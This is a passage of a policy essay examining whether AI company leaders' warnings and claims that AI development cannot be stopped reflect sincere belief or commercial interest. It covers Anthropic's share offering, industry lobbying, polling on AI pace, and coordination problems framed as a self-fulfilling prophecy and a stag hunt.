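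So neither Karpf's argument nor Sacks's depends on Amodei lying. A chief executive who believes his own warnings may still have investors and rivals who leave him little room to act. He may also sincerely prefer whichever remedy costs his company least, perhaps without noticing why. An industry can be full of hype without anybody deceiving anyone if investors give the most money to the people who expect the most from AI. Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) makes a similar point when it calls hype a structural part of an economy dominated by venture capital.

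### The money, and who could fire whom

Anthropic raised about $81 billion on 19 November 2026 in one of the largest public share offerings in history. By the end of the first day, investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites estimates that Amodei's stake was worth about $20 billion at the offering price and that 598 employees might each hold at least $100 million in shares.

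AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) reports that, according to a leaked filing, Anthropic has also committed to buy $518 billion of compute over the next decade and must pay for most of it whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly, that would be about $52 billion a year, or roughly 75% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. A company with such bills could delay a model by six weeks but could hardly stop selling new ones for several years.

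Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about AI, thinks investors keep the companies developing it. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said he believed that each chief executive of a main AI company "wants to disarm" but that investors would fire anyone who did it alone. Some had told him so privately, according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. This account is second-hand, and a chief executive risks nothing by telling a well-known campaigner that he has no choice.

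Russell's claim isn't literally true of everyone. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders cannot fire him. Anthropic's seven co-founders asked shareholders to approve special shares that would give them a combined 50.1 per cent of the votes. They presented this as protection for the company's safety mission. If they hold those votes, Amodei cannot give the threat of dismissal as his reason for declining to do something.

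A broader version of the claim is more convincing. Even a chief executive whom nobody can fire depends on investors and staff who can take their money or skills elsewhere. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, which had no duty to maximise profit, dismissed Altman. He was back within five days, after investors pressed for his return and nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

### Did the fear come before the product?

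The fear of advanced AI is much older than the companies' products, which suggests that they did not invent it to sell AI. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, which then had nothing to sell, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Altman published his fears before he had an AI company. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI safety in 2016, while he worked at Google, though it dealt with accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase.

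This rules out the idea that executives made up the danger to promote ChatGPT or Claude. But founders have to attract money and staff even before they have a product, and Altman's 2015 email to Musk shows that fear could help with that.

Private documents from OpenAI's early days support the same conclusion. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe one. Until then, he wrote, sharing was the best strategy "for recruitment purposes". The email, which OpenAI itself published in 2024, suggests that the founders' fear was real and that the openness they had advertised as a remedy was partly a way to hire people. It can't show what anyone believes now. The more recent evidence is mainly reported conversations, such as those Russell and Coxon describe,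 and it suggests that executives are at least as afraid in private as in public.

### Costs, and people with nothing to sell

A warning is more believable when the speaker loses something by it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed models, giving up some of their lead. Warnings can also hurt a company if the government believes them. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks. Calling a product dangerous is a risky way to sell it, though nobody has shown that Anthropic's own warnings prompted the order.

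Anthropic's co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). If they do, greed will be a poor explanation of their behaviour, although they would still keep about $4 billion each on average. They also still have a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because a higher share price means more money for causes they care about.

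People without a stake in the companies share the fear, including Russell, Bengio, Hinton and many of the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed. Some critics say the safety movement is not really independent. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, points out that Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic, also helps to fund a centre that places journalists in newsrooms to cover AI. Such ties are a good reason to check who pays for a study or article, but they can't explain why Turing voiced a similar fear decades before the companies existed.

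Many people who profit from AI dismiss the fear. Nadella did so in 2023, and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that it was "becoming a panic". Nvidia became one of the world's most valuable companies without warning customers that AI running on its chips might kill them. If fear were simply good advertising, more of the industry would use it. It probably works best for Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company.

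Outsiders agree much less with the inevitability claim. Russell thinks governments can act together to pull back from the brink, and Karpf writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". Some people with nothing to sell also think a stop is hopeless. Toner, for example, thinks binding agreements in general are hopeless. But the companies are much more united on this point than the independent people who share their fear.

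### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Anthropic's June proposals would apply only to the largest developers, which doesn't fit well with the simplest form of the capture charge, that the company wants to burden start-ups with paperwork. In a post archived by The Code, someone speaking for Anthropic says the company tries to slow frontier companies while giving small ones an advantage.

Small companies can still suffer, because many build on models that others give away. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports Sacks's argument that treating Chinese open models as tainted by theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. He said the start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor had both built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A start-up could be exempt from every safety test and still lose the free model its product depends on. Amodei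 wants tighter export controls and stronger action against distillation. He has security reasons for both, but they would also help Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors.

Other parts of his plan would put a leading company at a disadvantage. If regulators held Anthropic at a capability threshold until its safeguards improved, a rival three months behind could catch up in that time. The proposed waiting period would hurt leaders less, because each follower would also have to wait. InfoCom reports that Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws and leave companies that obeyed the new rules open to lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite. OpenAI came closer to such a request in March 2025, when it offered to work with the federal government in return for regulatory relief, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem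 recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026).

Sacks would rather rely on liability than on government approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. Karpf, who agrees with Sacks on little else, also wants the government to hold companies liable for harm.

The best evidence for regulatory capture comes from Hassabis's proposal for a body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that Altman, Musk and Nadella all praised the idea. Such a body might work, but its support among rivals is a reason to ask how much it would demand of them. By contrast, Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's tougher November plan met with little enthusiasm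 outside Anthropic.

### What the companies lobby for

OpenAI's lobbying has at times contradicted its public statements. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most capable models. The following month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act, partly by arguing that general-purpose systems like GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. The company said such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta opposed the bill too, and the governor vetoed it.

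Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is more mixed. It first asked California's legislators to limit the state's power to act before harm occurred. After they amended the bill, it said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Two years later, Amodei wanted regulators to be able to block a model before release. He may have changed his mind because the models had become more dangerous, but in 2024 Anthropic helped weaken this kind of power when a legislature was close to granting it.

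Individuals and companies also spend money on elections. Brockman, who signed OpenAI's statements on the dangers of superintelligence, is a major donor to Leading the Future. This political fund opposes strict state AI laws and says it wants a single national framework. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Federal lobbying is rising fast. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million in the third quarter of 2026, each a record for the company. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's spending at $5.9 million. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* describes the companies as trying to limit regulation, but the totals can't prove this. Companies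 must disclose the subjects they lobbied on, but Exame cautions that these lists don't show whether a company supported or opposed a measure. Anthropic's list included export controls, which it publicly supports, while OpenAI's included safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors.

### How much does interest explain?

Commercial interest does not explain well why the fear exists, because some people held it long before they could profit from it and others never will profit from it. It may help explain how often companies repeat the fear and which dangers they stress. Amodei, for example, emphasizes the danger from authoritarian states, which makes an American company's success look like a matter of national security.

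Self-interest is a better explanation for the inevitability claim. Amodei changed his mind about slowing down but not about stopping, and Anthropic could survive a slowdown but not a stop. Self-interest may have shaped his judgement, but he could also hold this position because slowing down really is easier than stopping. Outlook India found no evidence that he timed his September essay to help the share offering. Still, Anthropic has committed $518 billion to future compute, so he is badly placed to judge whether the world could do without it.

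The companies' self-interest shows most clearly in the remedies they propose. OpenAI wanted licences in one capital while seeking lighter rules in another, and Amodei's plan would restrain his Chinese competitors as well as his own company. Some of these remedies may be good. But Altman and Amodei both say there is a serious chance of catastrophe, and neither has proposed that his own company give up building frontier AI now.

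## Can the belief that AI cannot be stopped make itself true?

When Altman or Amodei says that nobody can stop AI development, his rivals may conclude that he will carry on. That would give them a reason to carry on too, and he could then point to them as evidence for his claim. The claim could therefore help make itself true, even if everyone who repeats it is sincere.

### How a false belief comes true

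The sociologist Robert Merton named this process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a sound bank in 1932 that becomes the subject of a false rumour that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour rush to withdraw their money, and so many do so at once that the bank fails, which makes the rumour true. Merton contrasted this with predicting the return of Halley's comet, which does not affect its orbit. He also described two nations that believe war between them is "inevitable". Each responds to the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and their growing stockpiles help bring about the war.

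With AI, the process might begin when one company hires more researchers and orders more chips because it expects another to keep building more capable models. The second company sees the orders, decides that the first will never stop, and expands too, which gives the first company evidence for what it had only assumed.

According to Biggs's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), people caught up in such a process don't realise that their own belief helped produce the result. Because events confirm the belief, they assume it was true from the start. So a decade of racing between AI companies does not show that they had to race. Altman proposed OpenAI because he expected Google to build AI, and Musk presented xAI by saying that a pause did not seem realistic. Both companies then became competitors for other developers to worry about.

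### How much confidence restraint needs

Suppose two companies are in a stag hunt. If the rival holds back, a company gains 4 by doing the same instead of racing. If the rival races, a company that holds back loses 6. Let *q* be the company's confidence that its rival will hold back. Restraint is worth choosing only if

4*q* > 6(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 0.6

If both companies are 70 per cent confident that the other will hold back, both hold back, and seeing the other do so makes each more confident. But suppose a prominent speech persuades them that a slowdown is hopeless, and their confidence falls to 50 per cent. Both now race, although they want the same things as before and fear AI just as much. After a year of watching each other race, they may be only 20 per cent confident, and bringing them back above 60 per cent would take a much bigger change.

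A company can end up racing even if it knows its rival would prefer to hold back. It only has to think the rival expects *it* to race. Beliefs about what others believe or will do are called second-order beliefs.

Restraint is harder with more competitors, because any one of them could spoil the slowdown. A company with four rivals might need to be 60 per cent confident that all of them will hold back. If their decisions are independent, each must be about 88 per cent likely to do so. At 80 per cent each, the chance that all four hold back is only 41 per cent. In practice the companies watch each other closely, so a public commitment by one could raise confidence in all of them and a defection could destroy it.

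The belief is not a self-fulfilling prophecy if a capable company or state would go on regardless, because Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at first, and in that case it was true all along. The same holds if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, doubted in 2025 that a race between states had begun. They argued that governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and developers gave many advanced models away. If the race had not begun, a state could still have chosen differently, but this does not show that every state would have.

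A single determined builder may also be slow. Suppose the only company that would never stop needs twelve years to build superintelligence alone, while five companies that compete and copy each other's methods need four. Someone will then build it whatever anybody believes, but the prediction that someone will build it within four years comes true only because the other companies believed it and joined in.

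### What the public wants and what it expects

Only governments could force every company to slow down, so it matters whether voters want a slowdown and whether they think one is possible. Pollsters have asked people whether they want one much more often than whether they think it could happen.

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held this view in February 2026, while 19 per cent thought the pace was about right and 2 per cent thought it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 64 per cent, from an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with only about half of Republicans.

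CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

In polls, most American voters favour careful AI development even when the question mentions China. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that when Fox News made registered voters choose, 8 in 10 wanted to develop AI carefully and 2 in 10 wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The question did not mention that being careful might mean losing America's lead. The polling firm Change Research asked about this trade-off in a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, and they still preferred rules (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026). Voters are more divided on working with other governments. In a May 2026 survey of 1,002 registered voters by Fox News (2026), 51 per cent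 wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and 49 per cent wanted it to act independently.

Poll answers depend heavily on the wording. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, reports that 57 per cent of voters supported banning local data centres, but support fell to 38 per cent when the poll offered safety standards as an alternative. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes a 2023 survey in which 49 per cent said AI development was too fast, yet 71 per cent agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". At least 22 per cent therefore supported slowing AI development without having said it was too fast. People tend to agree with the statements in a poll, so *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) also asked whether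 they *opposed* such regulation and reversed the scores.

Support for stopping AI also depends on what people have just read. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports experiments in which information about deceptive uses of AI in elections increased support for stopping AI development altogether. Even without this information, 39 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats in one control group supported a ban. A poll taken soon after the attack on Hugging Face may partly reflect reactions to that news.

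The closest thing to a direct measure of perceived inevitability is a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran it, defined superhuman AI in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) as AI that significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Thirty per cent of respondents said nobody should ever develop it, and another 34 per cent wanted developers to wait until they could show that it was safe and controllable. But 67 per cent expected somebody to develop it, and only 23 per cent expected something to prevent it. Since 64 per cent objected to building superhuman AI under present conditions and 67 per cent expected it to be built, at least 31 per cent must have held both views.

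The survey question was about what will happen, not what could happen. Someone who expects superhuman AI may think that governments could easily prevent it but won't try. Some of the 23 per cent expected technical obstacles to prevent it, rather than a decision to stop. Respondents had also just read that several companies intended to build superhuman AI, which may have made it seem more likely.

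Bryson Gillette also tested how much people knew about what AI can already do.

| Knowledge of current AI | Never build superhuman AI, or only once shown safe | Expect it to be developed | Expect it to be prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 72% | 77% | 15% |
| Moderate | 64% | 66% | 24% |
| Low | 49% | 54% | 31% |

The people who knew most were both the most opposed to superhuman AI and the most convinced that it was coming. If expecting something always led people to rationalise it, they should have been the least opposed. But the pattern for expectations reversed when knowledge was self-assessed. Of those who called their knowledge advanced or expert, 36 per cent expected something to prevent superhuman AI, compared with 17 per cent of those who claimed a basic understanding.

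A person can keep objecting to AI and still give up on doing anything about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries about losing his job to AI, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," and added, "It's going to evolve."

### What people think other people want

Theusch might feel less powerless if he knew how many Americans agreed with him. Psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when most members of a group are wrong about what most of the others think.

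In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) measured how much Americans underestimate each other's concern about climate change and support for climate policies. They asked 6,119 American adults what percentage of the country supported various policies, then compared the answers with national polls that had used the same descriptions. Two-thirds of Americans supported a carbon tax that returned the money through tax breaks, but the average guess was 37 per cent. Eighty per cent supported building wind and solar power on public land, but the average guess was 43 per cent. The average guess was also 43 per cent for the share of Americans who worried about climate change, which was actually about two-thirds.

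Between 79 and 88 per cent of the sample guessed too low, depending on the question. Both Democrats and Republicans did so, as did people in every state. People who are unsure of a percentage often guess something near the middle, but this alone would not bring the average guess below 50, so Americans seem to have mistaken a large majority for a minority.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study for AI. One would be cheap to run, since a pollster would only have to ask people whether they support slowing AI and then what share of the country they think agrees. There are reasons to expect a gap between actual and perceived support. Sparkman and colleagues cite research showing that people's perceptions of public opinion can lag decades behind, especially when opinion has changed recently but policy has not. Opinion on AI may have shifted since 2023, and Congress has not passed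 a law to slow AI. But newspapers often report polls about AI, so people may have a roughly accurate idea of public opinion.

Americans may be more mistaken about China. In a July 2026 survey, three times as many said that China was ahead in developing AI as said that the United States was, though many were unsure (Pew Research Center, 2026). Most comparisons of the two countries' leading models suggest the opposite. People who think America is already losing will find it harder to believe that the country can risk waiting.

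The second-order beliefs of executives, researchers and officials matter most. If Russell and Coxon are right about what executives and staff say in private, many people at each company could be overestimating how determined the others are. "Pacing the Frontier" may have helped simply by letting employees see one another's names.

Correcting such mistakes may not change much by itself. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* tested this in 11 countries and found that telling people about the real consensus did little to make them act. Merton also thought that education alone rarely breaks the circle. His main example was American trade unions, whose white members kept Black workers out because they saw them as strikebreakers. Many of the excluded workers then took strikebreaking jobs because they could get few others. Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in the industries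 where unions admitted Black workers, but the unions had to admit them before anyone could see that the belief was wrong.

### Promises that depend on other people

Several campaigns have tried to change what people expect of each other. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it (Transformer, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*). Five Nobel laureates signed it. Fortune (2025) also lists among the signatories Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, and Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Bush and Obama.

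The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey published alongside the statement, stressed that only 5 per cent of Americans wanted companies to develop such AI as quickly as possible. A politician who privately favoured a ban could now see that allies in both parties would back one. But the heads of the frontier companies did not sign the statement, and it committed nobody to anything, so companies learned little from it about how their rivals would behave.

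In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop developing advanced AI. Michaël Trazzi also went on hunger strike, outside Google DeepMind's office in London. He wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major AI companies agreed to stop too. Hassabis made no such promise at the time. In January 2026, an interviewer in Davos asked him whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause, and he said he thought so.

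Hassabis risked very little by saying this, because his condition may never be met. His answer still suggests that for him the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic took a similar position in June. But if each company will act only when the other does, both may wait indefinitely.

A pledge that takes effect only when enough others have signed can solve this problem. In the example above, a company that is 30 per cent confident in its rival expects to lose 3 by holding back (0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 6). If it instead signs a pledge that binds neither company until both have signed, it loses nothing when the rival refuses. It expects to gain 1.2 if it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival will sign and comply, and no chance that the rival will sign and cheat. Once the pledge takes effect, though, each company must again be at least 60 per cent confident that the other is complying,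 so they still need inspectors.

Campaigners already use pledges like this. Supporters of Yudkowsky and Soares can promise to march in Washington against superintelligence if 100,000 people make the same promise. Companies would find such pledges harder to make, since consumers have already sued four of them over vaguer public statements. Each company could promise Congress that it would support a speed limit once its main rivals did, which would probably be safer than a pledge between competitors.

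Whether a pledge ever takes effect can depend on how many parties must join first. The 1996 nuclear test ban cannot take effect until all 44 countries on a list ratify it, and nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer needed only 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. It came into force in 1989, and it restricted trade with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join. Hassabis's condition, every company and every country, is even stricter than the test ban's. A lower threshold would be easier to reach but would leave some developers outside. That is a greater risk with AI than it was with the ozone layer, because a single company outside the agreement might build superintelligence, while a small country outside the Montreal Protocol did only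 a little damage.

### Zuboff's objection and the cost of false hope

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist who taught at Harvard Business School, criticised what she called "inevitabilism" in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She was writing about companies that collect personal data, whose leaders described a world full of sensors as the next stage of progress. Zuboff argued that such talk makes choices serving particular companies look like laws of technology, so people stop resisting. She reported that nearly all the data specialists she interviewed saw the rhetoric as a cover for commercial aims.

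Her criticism partly fits AI. The phrase "cannot be stopped" hides decisions that a few companies and governments make, and she would predict Theusch's resignation. But a company that stopped collecting personal data would not have to fear that a hostile state would use the data to dominate it. The table above also suggests that people can be sure superhuman AI is coming without accepting it.

Some people who work on AI safety think the more dangerous mistake is to hope for a halt that never comes. In January 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, urged people to prepare for an AI company in such a hurry that only about ten of its staff work on preventing an AI takeover, and those ten would need safeguards that were cheap and ready to use. If everyone who could develop such safeguards spent the next few years campaigning for a treaty, and the treaty failed, the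 ten would have no safeguards to use. A government that wrongly expected its rivals to stop could make a worse mistake if it held back alone and lost its lead to a more reckless rival.

This is good advice for a researcher who knows how to test models and has no influence in Beijing, but it is a poor reason to announce that a slowdown is impossible. A country can prepare for war without saying that war is inevitable, and in Merton's example, saying so helps cause the war. People can also work on both problems. For example, a slowdown would require embedded evaluators, who would also be useful in a race.

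The harm done by saying that AI cannot be stopped depends on who says it. If a junior engineer does, hardly anyone's expectations change. When Amodei stopped saying that slowing down was untenable, Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him within hours. They may have been waiting for someone to go first, although the attack on Hugging Face had also just given them all the same reason to worry. Bessent meant to describe China when he said that America can't pause because China won't. But to Chinese officials, his remark is a statement by the US Treasury Secretary that America will not pause.
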